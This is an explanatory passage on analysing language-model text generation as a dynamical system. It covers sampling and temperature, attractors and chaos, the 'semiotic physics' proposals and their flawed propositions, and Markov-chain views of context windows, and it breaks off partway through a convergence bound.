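# Semiotic Physics and the Dynamical-Systems Analysis of Text Generated by Language Models

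## How text is generated and what a dynamical system is

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program generates text by running the model in a loop. It picks one candidate according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Kirchner and colleagues (2023), in the Alignment Forum post *Semiotic physics*, gave that name to the study of this loop in the manner of physics ("semiotic" means having to do with signs). Their approach treats the model as the laws of motion and the text as a path that follows them, and it describes the path with ideas from the mathematics of motion, such as attractors and chaos. Physicists, machine-learning theorists and control theorists have also treated the loop as a dynamical system, largely independently, and they do not all mean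 the same thing by that term.

### The generation loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments such as "ing". GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The context is all the tokens a model reads when it chooses the next one. At the start, the context is just the user's prompt.

At each step the network computes from the context one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It divides each logit by a number called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides by the sum of these quantities over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. For a token *i* with logit *z_i*, at temperature *T*:

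*p_i* = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*/*T*)

A sampler draws one token with these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the program reaches a length limit. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the network's weights do not change during generation. So only the text is carried from one step to the next.

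Take the context "The cat sat on the" and pretend that the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| roof | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The logits are the same in both columns, but lowering the temperature increases the effect of the gaps between them. The logit for "mat" is one unit higher than the logit for "sofa", which makes "mat" 2.7 times as likely as "sofa" at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a body in contact with a heat bath occupies a particular state, if the energy of that state is taken to be minus the logit.

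At temperature 1, about one run in four continues with "sofa". From then on, the model has a different context and produces different logits, so a single draw can make two runs from the same prompt diverge permanently. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it makes generation deterministic, apart from ties and rounding errors.

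Most deployed systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *k* = 2 at temperature 1, "mat" rises to 0.731, "sofa" rises to 0.269, and "roof" drops out. Nucleus sampling, or top-*p*, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.8, it keeps two tokens at temperature 1 but only "mat" at temperature 0.5, where the probability of "mat" alone exceeds 0.8. Farid correctly remarks that such rules change the probabilities but not the structure of the loop. Truncation still matters for theorems because it makes most continuations impossible, whereas a plain softmax gives every token a nonzero probability and so leaves every continuation possible.

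The network computes the logits from the tokens. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies in detail Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model in which each of 151,936 tokens has an embedding of 896 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 6 to about 100 in current transformers (the standard design for language models). In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and further computation adjusts each vector separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state at the last position, so the earlier text can affect the choice of the next token only through that one vector.

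Researchers run these experiments on base models and chat models. Developers make a base model by training a network to predict the next token across a large body of text, and the model then continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well answer, or it may instead add four more quiz questions, since many web pages look like that. To get a chat model, developers train the base model further on conversations and on ratings of its replies, until the loop reliably produces the assistant's side of a dialogue. The software around a chat model also wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. In Jones's experiments, for instance, the fixed text in front of the loop contains an instruction that tells the model it is an AI talking with another AI, then the message "Hello!", and then the markers that open the assistant's turn. The loop is the same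 for both kinds of model, but the extra training changes the probabilities, which are the rule of motion. Farid's results on repetition come from GPT-2 and from Pythia, a family of base models built for research, so they may not carry over to a chat assistant.

### A dynamical system in numbers

A dynamical system consists of a state, a notion of time and a rule that takes the state at one time to the state at the next. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the usual definition of a deterministic system as one whose current state fixes its whole future. The state therefore has to include everything the rule depends on. If two situations with the same supposed state can develop differently under a deterministic rule, the description of the state is incomplete.

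The logistic map, which biologists introduced as a model of insect populations, shows most of the vocabulary with one line of arithmetic. The state is a number *u*, the population as a fraction of some maximum, and the rule is

*u*(next) = μ × *u* × (1 − *u*)

where μ sets the rate of growth.

When μ is 2.5, the value 0.6 is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged, because 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. A population that starts at 0.1 moves through 0.225, 0.436, 0.615, 0.592 and 0.604 and approaches 0.6, eventually from alternating sides. The slope of the rule near 0.6 is about −0.5, so each step roughly halves a small deviation from 0.6 and flips its sign. This makes 0.6 an attractor, a state (or set of states) that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. Zero is also a fixed point, but the slope there is 2.5 and a population slightly above zero moves away, so a fixed point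 need not be an attractor. Likewise, a passage of text that repeats itself is an attractor only if neighbouring passages end up in the same repetition.

The basin of attraction of 0.6 is the set of starting values that lead to it, which here is every number strictly between 0 and 1. A starting value of 1.1 has no meaning as an insect population, but the formula can still be applied to it. It gives −0.275, then −0.877, and the values keep decreasing towards minus infinity.

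Raising μ to 3.2 moves the fixed point to 0.6875, where the slope is −1.2. Errors now grow, and from almost every starting value between 0 and 1, the sequence settles instead into alternating between 0.513 and 0.799. This periodic orbit of period two is the attractor at that setting.

At μ = 4 almost every trajectory wanders over the whole interval without settling. The Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, distinguishes this behaviour from settling. For a map like this one, it equals the average logarithm of the slope's absolute value along the trajectory. It is −0.69 at μ = 2.5, −0.92 at μ = 3.2 and +0.69 at μ = 4. The last value is the natural logarithm of 2, so the gap between two nearby trajectories doubles on average at every step, and a difference of one part in a million grows to the size of the interval in about twenty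 steps. Motion is called chaotic when it stays within bounds, never repeats, and magnifies small differences exponentially in this way.

Text fits this last definition awkwardly because the smallest possible edit to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Jaca and colleagues instead change the prompt's embeddings, which can be altered by arbitrarily small amounts. Kirchner and colleagues propose measuring distance in meaning, using software that maps texts to vectors. Both approaches require the researcher to choose a distance measure, and the exponent depends on that choice in a way that it does not for insects.

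### When the rule is random

Ordinary sampling makes the rule random. The current state no longer determines the next state, only the probabilities of the possible next states, so where a trajectory ends up is also random. If those probabilities depend on nothing else, the system is a Markov chain. Its long-run behaviour, if it has one, is described by a stationary distribution, a probability distribution over states that stays the same after another step.

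Randomness also undermines the idea of an attractor. A particle in one of two valleys separated by a low ridge is an example. Without noise, the bottom of each valley is an attractor, and the particle stays there forever. With random kicks, it eventually receives enough in a row to cross the ridge. Farid simulates such a particle with a ridge of height 0.25 and noise of intensity 0.06. It rests in one valley for a long time, hops quickly to the other, and rests there. Each valley is a metastable state, which the system stays near for a long time but eventually leaves. The average wait grows exponentially with the ridge height divided by the noise intensity, according to a formula the physicist Hendrik Kramers published in 1940. For Farid's valley, the formula gives an average wait of about 290 units of time, or about 18,500 if the noise is halved.

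An observer who watches for a thousand units would therefore wrongly call the quieter valley an attractor. The same mistake is possible with generated text. Suppose a model is repeating a phrase and has a 0.99 probability of staying on it at each token. The repetition then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting another hundred tokens, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting another thousand. Under greedy decoding, the same loop could be a true periodic orbit. A report of an attractor in sampled text therefore means little unless it gives the temperature and the length of the run.

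### What counts as the state

These terms have no meaning for text until someone defines the state, and much of the dispute depends on which definition they choose.

Kirchner and colleagues define the state as the latest token and the trajectory as the sequence of tokens. This keeps the notation simple, but several readers immediately objected because the next token depends on far more than the last one. For example, almost anything can follow "the" if the earlier text is unknown.

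Farid treats the whole context as the state. This state contains everything the model needs, so generation is a Markov chain. But the context grows by one token at every step, so the chain can never return to a state it has already visited. It therefore has no fixed points or periodic orbits in the strict sense, and Farid accepts that "loops" then refers only to the recent tokens.

Real models can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called the context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as the sequence of tokens in this window. Once the window is full, adding a new token removes the oldest, so the number of states is finite, though usually enormous. The paper's toy model, with two symbols and a window of three tokens, has 14 states (two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three), and those of length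 three can recur.

Jaca and colleagues track the hidden state of the newest token, at a fixed layer, from one token to the next. They distinguish this path from the one a single token's vector takes through the layers during one step. The hidden state is a list of real numbers, so distances between states can be computed directly. But each new state also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which attention uses, so the plotted path is better thought of as one measurement of a larger system.

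Jones simplifies the state by changing the system. His loop feeds back the soft token, the probability-weighted average of the embeddings, instead of drawing a token. In the example above, the soft token would be 0.665 of "mat" plus 0.245 of "sofa" plus 0.090 of "roof". The prompt stays fixed and each soft token replaces the one before it, so the state is one vector and the rule is deterministic. Jones says explicitly that ordinary sampled generation is a different system.

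Whether a generated text counts as a fixed point depends on what we choose as the state. Suppose a model writes "0 0 0 0 0" without end. If the state is the last token, or a window of three tokens that has already filled with zeros, the system is at a fixed point. If the state is the whole context, the system never repeats a state, because each new zero makes the context longer. If the state is a hidden vector, the answer depends on whether the vectors converge as the zeros accumulate, which has to be measured.

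Researchers have formally described text generation as a dynamical system in four main ways. Kirchner and colleagues treat generated text as a path through a landscape of meanings, in which stories and characters may act as attractors. Zekri and colleagues model generation as a finite Markov chain and derive its long-run behaviour. Control theorists treat it as a system that a user steers through the prompt, and they study its reachable set, the outputs that some allowed prompt can produce. Jones uses a deterministic map and can apply the theory of such maps directly, but studies something other than ordinary text. A sceptic can accept all these definitions and still object that they add little: contexts never recur, the choice of distance is subjective, and theorems apply to text only if text generation meets their conditions. Researchers disagree about whether tiny differences in input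 or arithmetic grow, whether the model's uncertainty follows a regular course during sampling, whether repetition loops are attractors or only metastable, and whether repeated rewriting and conversations between models settle. They also disagree about whether hidden states form a proper state space, whether a generated character recovers after a disturbance, and which theorems of dynamics still hold for text.

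## The semiotic physics view of generated text

The semiotic physics view grew out of *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022). The essay proposed that a language model is related to the text it generates as a law of physics is related to the events it governs. The laws of motion are the same for every throw of a ball, and the ball's path depends on how someone throws it. Likewise, the model's weights stay fixed, the prompt supplies the starting conditions, and each generated text is one of the many histories the law allows.

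The best argument for this comparison starts from how developers train base models. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a real text, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Suppose that in some context the next word is "rain" 70 per cent of the time and "snow" otherwise. A model that puts probability *q* on "rain" scores 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*) on average, which is highest at *q* = 0.7. The true probabilities always give the best average score, so training pushes the model towards the rule by which real text continues. Physicists similarly infer the laws of nature from examples of what followed what. janus points out that someone with unlimited examples from every starting condition could count the outcomes. With fewer examples, a learner needs a more compact rule, which also covers conditions missing from the sample. That would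 explain how a model can continue a story unlike any in its training data.

The comparison with physics also separates the law from the things that obey it. The laws of physics govern how a student's pen moves during an exam, but a failing grade reflects only on the student. janus calls the model the simulator and whatever appears in its text, including characters, simulacra. On this account, knowledge and goals often belong to a particular character in a particular text. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells one of janus's examples, in which a user asked a question and got a poor answer, then asked the same network how a super-smart AI would answer the question and got a good one. A failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do on another.

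janus attached several caveats. The text in front of the model leaves out most of what caused the next word, such as the author's mood or the weather that day. Many different rules could also fit the training text equally well and disagree about unfamiliar text. And the strict version of the argument covers only models trained purely on prediction, so it does not automatically extend to chat models, whose developers also train them on ratings.

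*Simulators* ended with a promise to say more about the physics analogy. A seminar group took up the subject, and Kirchner and colleagues published their notes on 3 January 2023. They labelled the notes exploratory. A language model had drafted parts of them from summaries of a seminar transcript. After readers found errors in both of the post's propositions, Kirchner took responsibility and published a corrected version on 21 February.

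The corrected post refers readers with conceptual questions to a follow-up note by a participant called metasemi, who warns against reading the analogy as a claim that the model's world converges on the real one. A model can generate text about Harry Potter casting a spell as readily as about an engineer building a bridge. metasemi also argues that even if a future model predicted text by simulating human authors down to their brain cells, meaning would still be the useful level for explaining its text, just as nobody uses the Schrödinger equation to explain a novel, although its author is made of atoms.

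### The formal definitions

Kirchner and colleagues build their formalism from six objects.

| Object | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | *s̄* = (*s*₁, …, *s_M*) | A finite sequence of tokens |
| Transition rule | θ(*s̄*) | The probabilities of every possible next token, given the whole trajectory |
| Sampling procedure | φ(*s̄*) | One token, picked at random with those probabilities |
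| Evolution operator | ψ(*s̄*) = *s̄*φ(*s̄*) | The trajectory with the new token added at the end |
| Semantic map | μ | A function from token sequences to points in a space of meanings |
| Distance | δ | A number for how far apart two meanings are |

In the earlier example, the trajectory is "The cat sat on the", and the transition rule gives "mat" a probability of 0.665. The sampling procedure might pick "mat", in which case the evolution operator returns "The cat sat on the mat". Applying the operator repeatedly generates a text. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

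The first four objects restate the generation loop in symbols and allow a size comparison with physics. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024, so there are about 10^4814 possible full contexts. Kirchner and colleagues estimate that the universe has at least 10^(10^77) possible states, so the state space of text is tiny by comparison. The rule of motion, however, is much more complicated than its counterpart in physics. The Schrödinger equation fits on one line, but a network's rule has to contain a great deal of knowledge that is missing from the prompt. For example, a prompt may contain the name "Donald Trump" but not most of what a reader needs to know about him.

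The semantic map and the distance matter more for the theory's goals. Two texts can mean the same thing without sharing any words, so a useful measure of distance between texts has to compare meanings. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the software package sentence_transformers for the map. They concede that this may be circular, since it uses one language network to evaluate the output of another.

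### The coin-flip experiment

In the post's one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues had ada, a small OpenAI model, generate sequences of coin flips, with "0" for tails and "1" for heads. Each symbol is a single token, and they set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero. They then calculated how the probability of ending on each symbol depends on the length of the sequence.

The sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1. The flips were also not independent, since the probability of a 0 depended on earlier flips. The researchers also looked at the most likely sequence for each ending. With a fair coin, every sequence of *n* flips has probability 1/2^*n*, which falls quickly as *n* grows. With ada, the probability of the most likely sequence fell much more slowly. For the ending 0, that sequence was an unbroken run of zeros. After four or five repetitions, the model gave the next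 repetition a probability close to 1.

As an invented example, suppose the first five flips have probability 1/2 each and every later repetition has probability 0.99. A run of 100 zeros then has a probability of about 0.012, compared with about 8 × 10^−31 for any particular sequence of 100 fair flips.

The experiment shows that one small model's output depends strongly on its own recent output. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary text, because ada could not write a comma, change the subject or stop, and any of these might have ended the run. Kirchner and colleagues state that the same principle applies to other models but show data only from ada. Later experiments on repetition use full vocabularies and more models.

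### Attractors and chaos, defined but not measured

Kirchner and colleagues use the distance between meanings to define several terms from dynamics for text. When a model continues two token sequences with similar meanings, the Lyapunov exponent describes how the distance between the continuations grows or shrinks, and the Lyapunov time is how long the two texts take to become uncorrelated. An attractor sequence has a negative exponent, so small changes to the start make little difference to what follows. One of their examples is "I am a language model trained by OpenAI", ChatGPT's reply to many different attempts to get around its restrictions. A chaotic sequence has a positive exponent, which they expect of a story that grows from a random seed. An absorbing sequence is one the system cannot easily leave, and they give the earlier run of zeros as an example.

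They measure none of these quantities, though they do rank a few prompts, placing the opening of a Shakespeare poem below "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock" and that phrase below a random seed. They suggest estimating the exponents by running the model many times with different random seeds.

The definitions would need some work before anyone could use them this way. Two sampled runs from the same prompt usually diverge, so the distance between them grows from zero and no finite exponential rate describes it. An experimenter would have to separate the effect of changing the prompt from the effect of the random draws, for instance by using the same random numbers in both runs. A commenter also objected that attractor and chaotic sequences are both defined by the end of a text. This makes sense for an attractor, where many texts arrive at the same place, but the source of chaos should be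 near the beginning, where the texts start to diverge.

The post opens with three questions about a comic story GPT wrote, in which a lawyer gets a night-time call from a Google employee whose chatbot wants legal representation. It asks why GPT wrote exactly that story, which properties of a text predict how it will continue, and how someone could change those properties to get a desired result. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that semiotic physics cannot yet answer these questions in detail. They hope a mature theory would explain the particular story by the shape of an "attractor landscape", but they add in a footnote that the phrase contributes nothing without solid mathematics and effective algorithms. They also hope to import deep results such as the Poincaré recurrence theorem.

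A web search for the post's title found the post, an earlier draft, metasemi's note and the discussion around them, but no later experiments under the name "semiotic physics", though such a narrow search could have missed some. Jaca and colleagues, Jones and others have since measured exponents and looked for attractors without using the name.

### Proposed laws of narrative

Kirchner and colleagues draw on linguistics and theatre to explain where attractors in a space of meanings might come from. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers usually say as much as the listener needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe is false, stay relevant, and speak clearly. If a prompt mentions two bottles of wine on a table, Kirchner and colleagues think the model is unlikely to mention three bottles later, since a cooperative narrator would have given the right number at the start. They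 also apply the principle of Chekhov's gun, which holds that a gun shown in the first act must go off in a later one. By this principle, the wine bottles should matter later in the plot, and a prompt writer could place objects in a scene to steer what happens.

Other conventions have the opposite effect. If a prompt describes a team of brilliant researchers trying to make AI safe, the model might write that they succeed, but it might also write that they overlook a flaw and cause a disaster, because stories need tension and some are tragedies.

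These are plausible expectations about a system that learned from human writing, but the post contains no counts to support them. A basic test would be to generate several hundred continuations of a scene with the wine bottles and several hundred without, and count how often wine matters to the plot. Without such counts, the proposed laws can explain either outcome of the story, since the researchers' success can be attributed to the prompt and their failure to tragedy. Kirchner and colleagues describe the laws as rules of thumb and advise against relying on them where safety is at stake. They also warn that in text almost everything is correlated with everything else. Two bottles of wine could suggest a dinner party, a romance or alcoholism, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one detail.

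### Whether every long text becomes improbable

The post's two propositions concern "token bridges", which are token sequences that start with one given token and end with another. "Cat and a dog" is a bridge of length three from "cat" to "dog", because the model generates three tokens after "cat".

Proposition 1 originally stated that the probability of a bridge falls steadily as the bridge gets longer and approaches zero. Readers showed that both parts are false. The full count from 1 to 10 is longer than the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 but surely more probable, because 10 follows more naturally from 9 than from 7.

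The limit fails for a different reason. The probability of a long text is a product of many numbers below 1, but the product need not approach zero if those numbers approach 1 fast enough. A commenter imagined a model that has written *n* zeros and gives the next zero a probability of 1 − 1/*n*^1.001. The probability that the zeros never stop is extremely small but greater than zero. The arithmetic is easier if the probability is 1 − 1/*n*² and the text starts with two zeros. The run then has a chance of exactly 0.55 of reaching eleven zeros and 0.5 of lasting forever.

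Kirchner and colleagues repaired the proposition in two ways. They dropped the fixed final token, so the claim is now about the effect of adding one more token to a text. They also required the model to be "non-degenerate", meaning that, for some ε > 0, no token ever gets a probability greater than 1 − ε, apart from negligible exceptions. A particular text of *B* generated tokens then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*B*, which approaches zero as *B* grows.

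An ideal model with a limited context window and plain softmax sampling meets the condition. It has finitely many contexts and gives every token a nonzero probability in each, so the largest probability across all contexts is below 1. Greedy decoding violates the condition because it gives the chosen token a probability of 1. Nucleus sampling also violates it whenever it keeps a single candidate, as in the earlier example where only "mat" remained. The authors also acknowledge that a model in a very strong repetition loop might violate it in practice.

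The repaired proposition is correct but weak. It means only that any one long text is improbable if some uncertainty remains at every step, and it applies equally to a fair coin and a perfect model of English.

### How likely a text is to reach a given token

Proposition 2 is more ambitious. Many different bridges lead from "cat" to "dog" in a thousand tokens, far too many for anyone to add up their probabilities. Kirchner and colleagues propose to replace the whole sum with its largest term. For a bridge *s̄* of length *B*, they define the average action

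*J*(*s̄*) = −(1/*B*) Σ ln *P*(*s_i* | earlier tokens)

which is the average surprisal of its tokens. The probability of the bridge is then exp(−*B J*). The proposition states that for large *B* the total probability of reaching the target is roughly exp(−*B J*_min), where *J*_min is the smallest average action of any bridge. More exactly, if *P*_total is the total probability, then (1/*B*) ln *P*_total and −*J*_min have the same limit.

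If this were true, a researcher could estimate the probability that a model eventually writes some worrying phrase by finding the easiest route to it. But the proposition is false even after the February correction, as a fair coin shows. (This check and the calculations that follow from it are not taken from the post or its comments.)

When the coin is tossed *B* times, the probability that the last toss is heads is one half for every *B*, so its true rate of decay is 0. The formula instead predicts that this probability shrinks like 1/2^*B*, because each sequence has probability 1/2^*B* and therefore an average action of ln 2, or about 0.693. But 2^(*B*−1) sequences end in heads, and their probabilities add up to one half. With ten tosses, for example, there are 512 such sequences with probability 1/1,024 each.

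The mistake in the published proof is in its last step, which divides by the largest term and treats the remaining terms as vanishing because each shrinks exponentially. For a fair coin, these terms do not shrink at all, since every sequence is equally likely. Even when one sequence is more likely than all the others, the argument does not hold, because the number of sequences also grows exponentially and can offset how small each term is.

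The correct formula must account for the number of sequences. If the number of bridges with average action close to *j* grows like exp(*B S*(*j*)), where *S* is the entropy per token (entropy being the logarithm of the number of possibilities), then together these bridges contribute about exp(−*B*(*j* − *S*(*j*))). The true rate of decay is therefore the smallest value of *j* − *S*(*j*). For the fair coin, both terms are ln 2 and cancel. Similarly, in statistical mechanics, a system at a fixed temperature minimises its energy minus temperature times entropy, not its energy alone.

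| Event | True rate of decay | Rate from Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin ends on heads | 0 | 0.693 |
| A coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads ends on heads | 0 | 0.511 |
| A fair coin lands tails on the third toss | 0 | 0.693 |
| At least 60 per cent of a fair coin's tosses are heads | 0.020 | 0.693 |

The third row shows one of the events to which Kirchner and colleagues suggest applying their principle. The last row shows the kind of event actually covered by large deviation theory, the branch of probability they borrow from. That kind of event does become exponentially rare, but far more slowly than any single sequence does.

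The problem also goes beyond coins. If no token ever has a probability above 1 − ε, as Proposition 1 requires, then every bridge has an average action of at least −ln(1 − ε), and Proposition 2 implies that the probability of ending on any given token shrinks towards zero. But these probabilities must add up to 1 over the vocabulary. The two propositions therefore contradict each other for any model that meets the condition in every context.

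This casts doubt on how much can be concluded from the agreement that Kirchner and colleagues report between Proposition 2 and their coin data. Ada's probability of ending on 0 does not shrink with length, so its true rate of decay is zero. A long run of zeros has almost no surprisal per token, so the formula also gives a rate near zero. The two would agree for any model that gets stuck repeating itself, whether or not the formula works elsewhere. One commenter had pointed out that the most likely thousand-token text starting with "this" may be "this this this", and wondered whether the proposition addresses the wrong question.

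*P*_total is still at least exp(−*B J*_min), because a sum of probabilities is never smaller than its largest term. A researcher who finds one fairly likely route to a dangerous phrase therefore has a lower bound on the phrase's probability, but not an estimate of it.

### Objections to the state, the situation and the name

The longest argument in the comments was about calling a single token the state. Kirchner defended the choice by comparing text to a second-order mechanical system, such as a thrown ball. He takes the ball's state to be just its position, even though its motion also depends on the direction it came from. Similarly, the state of a text could be its latest token even though the next token depends on earlier ones. He offered to concede if given a compelling argument against this choice.

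In standard mechanics, a ball two metres above the ground may be rising or falling, so its height alone does not determine its future, and physicists include its velocity in the state. The equivalent for text is to include the earlier tokens, as metasemi and another participant had urged before publication. The dispute over what counts as the state affects the vocabulary more than the mathematics, since the transition rule already takes the whole trajectory as its input. The vocabulary still matters, because if the state is a single token, every later occurrence of "the" is a return to the same state, and statements about recurrence or fixed points become nearly meaningless.

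Another commenter doubted that text describes one evolving situation. For a series of coin tosses, the latest symbol might be enough to describe the current state, but someone writing out the digits of pi needs to know how many digits are already on the page. Novels jump between characters and include flashbacks. A non-fiction book might turn gloomy halfway through because its author lost a job, and then the relevant situation includes the author's life. The commenter also argued that a text shows only part of the situation it describes. A storyteller may imagine a princess in a blue dress and never mention the colour, so the text is at best a rendering of the state. One could answer that the model keeps a set of possible situations and narrows it as the text goes on, but then it is unclear what happens when the story has settled on a blue dress and a user calls it red.

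Kirchner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They describe generation as a process in which details that would already be fixed in real life, such as a character's intentions, stay open until a random draw settles them. This accounts for the undecided dress but not for the contradictory one. A commenter on *Simulators* accounted for both by treating the state of the simulated world as simply the text. A passage with a blue dress and a red one is then just another context, and the model assigns probabilities to continuations such as a correction, a joke or a change of clothes. This is the most defensible version of the view, but it is also much weaker, because the law now applies to texts and doesn't imply that anything inside the network corresponds to the princess.

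Reviewers of *Simulators* disagreed about how much is left after that concession. Oliver Habryka judged its core thesis wrong and said it had led people to false conclusions, for example that a model works internally by stepping a simulated person forward in time. Rohin Shah also rejected such claims about the mechanism, but defended the essay as a guide to what base models write. He suggested predicting a continuation by working out which real process most likely produced the text so far and asking what that process would write next. Habryka answered that this only describes the model's training task. In an earlier review, which appears in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus had written that the essay mostly makes obvious and uncontroversial points and gives people words for them. Shah agreed with that description. If it is right, the essay cannot supply the laws that researchers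 in semiotic physics are looking for, and those laws have to come from measurements.

Readers also objected to the name. One asked why the field wasn't called computational linguistics, since the posts never use the distinctions semiotics is known for, such as that between a symbol, which has its meaning by convention, and an icon, which resembles what it stands for. Another would have preferred "the complex dynamics of transformers". metasemi replied that the work is at a lower level than linguistics, closer to the study of firing neurons, and defended the word "semiotic" because the particles of this physics are pieces of language. Kirchner and colleagues give a better reason in the post, which is that ordinary physics acts directly on things, while a language model receives only signs and has to infer what they refer to before it can predict what comes next.

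Dynamical systems theory is most useful when a simple rule produces complicated behaviour, as in the logistic map. A language model's rule is enormously complicated, and one commenter suspected that its behaviour is not much more complicated. If so, researchers would learn more by studying the network's internals than its trajectories, which is an objection to the whole programme. He allowed that this depends on where the thinking happens, and that studying trajectories could become more useful if models came to rely on long chains of written reasoning. Developers have since built many models that reason this way, and these models do a larger share of their work through the repeated steps of generating text.

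## The view of a language model as a Markov chain

Zekri and colleagues define the state as the whole text in the context window. Under this definition, a language model is exactly a Markov chain, because the probabilities of its next state depend only on the current one. The theory of Markov chains therefore applies to it without any measurements. But the main theorems describe long-run behavior, which can take far more tokens to appear than any text contains.

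### From windows to states

The blog post *Transformers as Markov processes* notes that single tokens can also serve as states if the next token may depend on the previous *K* tokens, where *K* is the window length. This describes the same process in different notation.

The equivalence is exact only if the program computes the next token from only the text in the window. Most programs store vectors from earlier steps to save time, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) includes all of these vectors in the state. If a program discards the oldest token's vectors but keeps the others, the remaining vectors may still depend on that token, and the text in the window is no longer a complete state.

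A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens has *V* + *V*² + … + *V*^*K* states, which equals *V*(*V*^*K* − 1)/(*V* − 1). GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, so it has about 10^9628 states.

A transition matrix lists the probability of every possible move, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. For example, a model might have two tokens, A and B, and a window of two tokens. Suppose its logits depend only on the latest token, which gets a logit 4 higher than the other. At temperature 1, the model repeats that token with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−4), or 0.982, and switches with probability 0.018.

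| From / to | A | B | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| AA | 0 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

Most entries are zero because a window can only grow or slide by one token. AB can become BA or BB, for example, but not AA. A third of the entries here are non-zero, compared with about one in 10^9623 for GPT-3.

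### Why there is exactly one stationary distribution

The first two columns contain only zeros because a window that has grown to two tokens never shrinks. The states A and B are therefore transient, meaning that the chain can leave them and never return. Every text shorter than the full window is transient for the same reason.

Once the window is full, however, the chain can reach any other full window in exactly *K* steps, by generating the target's tokens in order until they have replaced all the old ones. A softmax at any temperature above zero gives each of those tokens a positive probability. So the full windows form a single class. The chain never leaves this class and keeps returning to every state in it.

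A window that consists of one repeated token can be followed by itself, so the chain doesn't have to go round in a cycle of fixed length, which could otherwise keep it from settling. Zekri and colleagues conclude that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any prompt. In the example, this distribution gives AA and BB a probability of 0.491 each, AB and BA 0.009 each, and the two short texts zero.

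*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the corresponding result for simpler models with contexts of fixed length. It adds that the share of time one long run spends in each context converges to that context's stationary probability, whose inverse is the average time between returns to the context.

As the length of the generated text goes to infinity, then, the prompt's influence fades away and the model can't stay stuck in any pattern forever. But any text that someone actually generates is finite, so it may depend on its prompt throughout, and it may get stuck in a pattern that lasts until the text ends.

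### A chain that looks trapped

At temperature 1, a run of the same token in the example lasts 1 + *e*^4 steps on average, or about 56. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effective gap to 8, and runs then last about 2,980 steps.

| Temperature | Probability of repeating | Average run | Chance that the next 1,000 tokens are all the same as the last | Steps until the prompt shifts the probability of A by less than 0.01 |
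|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.4 | about 10^−55 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 56 | about 10^−8 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 2,980 | 0.72 | 5,830 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 8.9 million | 0.9999 | 17 million |

The chain has one stationary distribution, in which each token has probability one half. But someone who generates 1,000 tokens at temperature 0.5 will most likely see only A after a prompt of A and only B after a prompt of B, and might well mistake the tokens for two attractors with separate basins. Both tokens are metastable, like the valleys in Farid's simulation, with the logit gap in place of the height of the ridge and the temperature in place of the noise. At temperature 0.25, no experiment of ordinary length could distinguish a metastable token from a real trap.

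Each step multiplies the distance from the stationary distribution by λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which is 0.964 at temperature 1 and 0.9993 at temperature 0.5. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) gives the general rule that the number of steps needed to approach the stationary distribution is proportional to 1/(1 − λ₂), which is about 28 steps at temperature 1 and 1,490 at temperature 0.5. Nobody can compute λ₂ for a matrix with 10^9628 rows, so researchers have to measure how long a real model stays in a loop.

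### The convergence bound

Zekri and colleagues also prove a bound on the speed of convergence. Let *m* be the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in exactly *K* steps. After *n* steps, with *n* at least *K*, the probability of any state differs from its stationary value by at most

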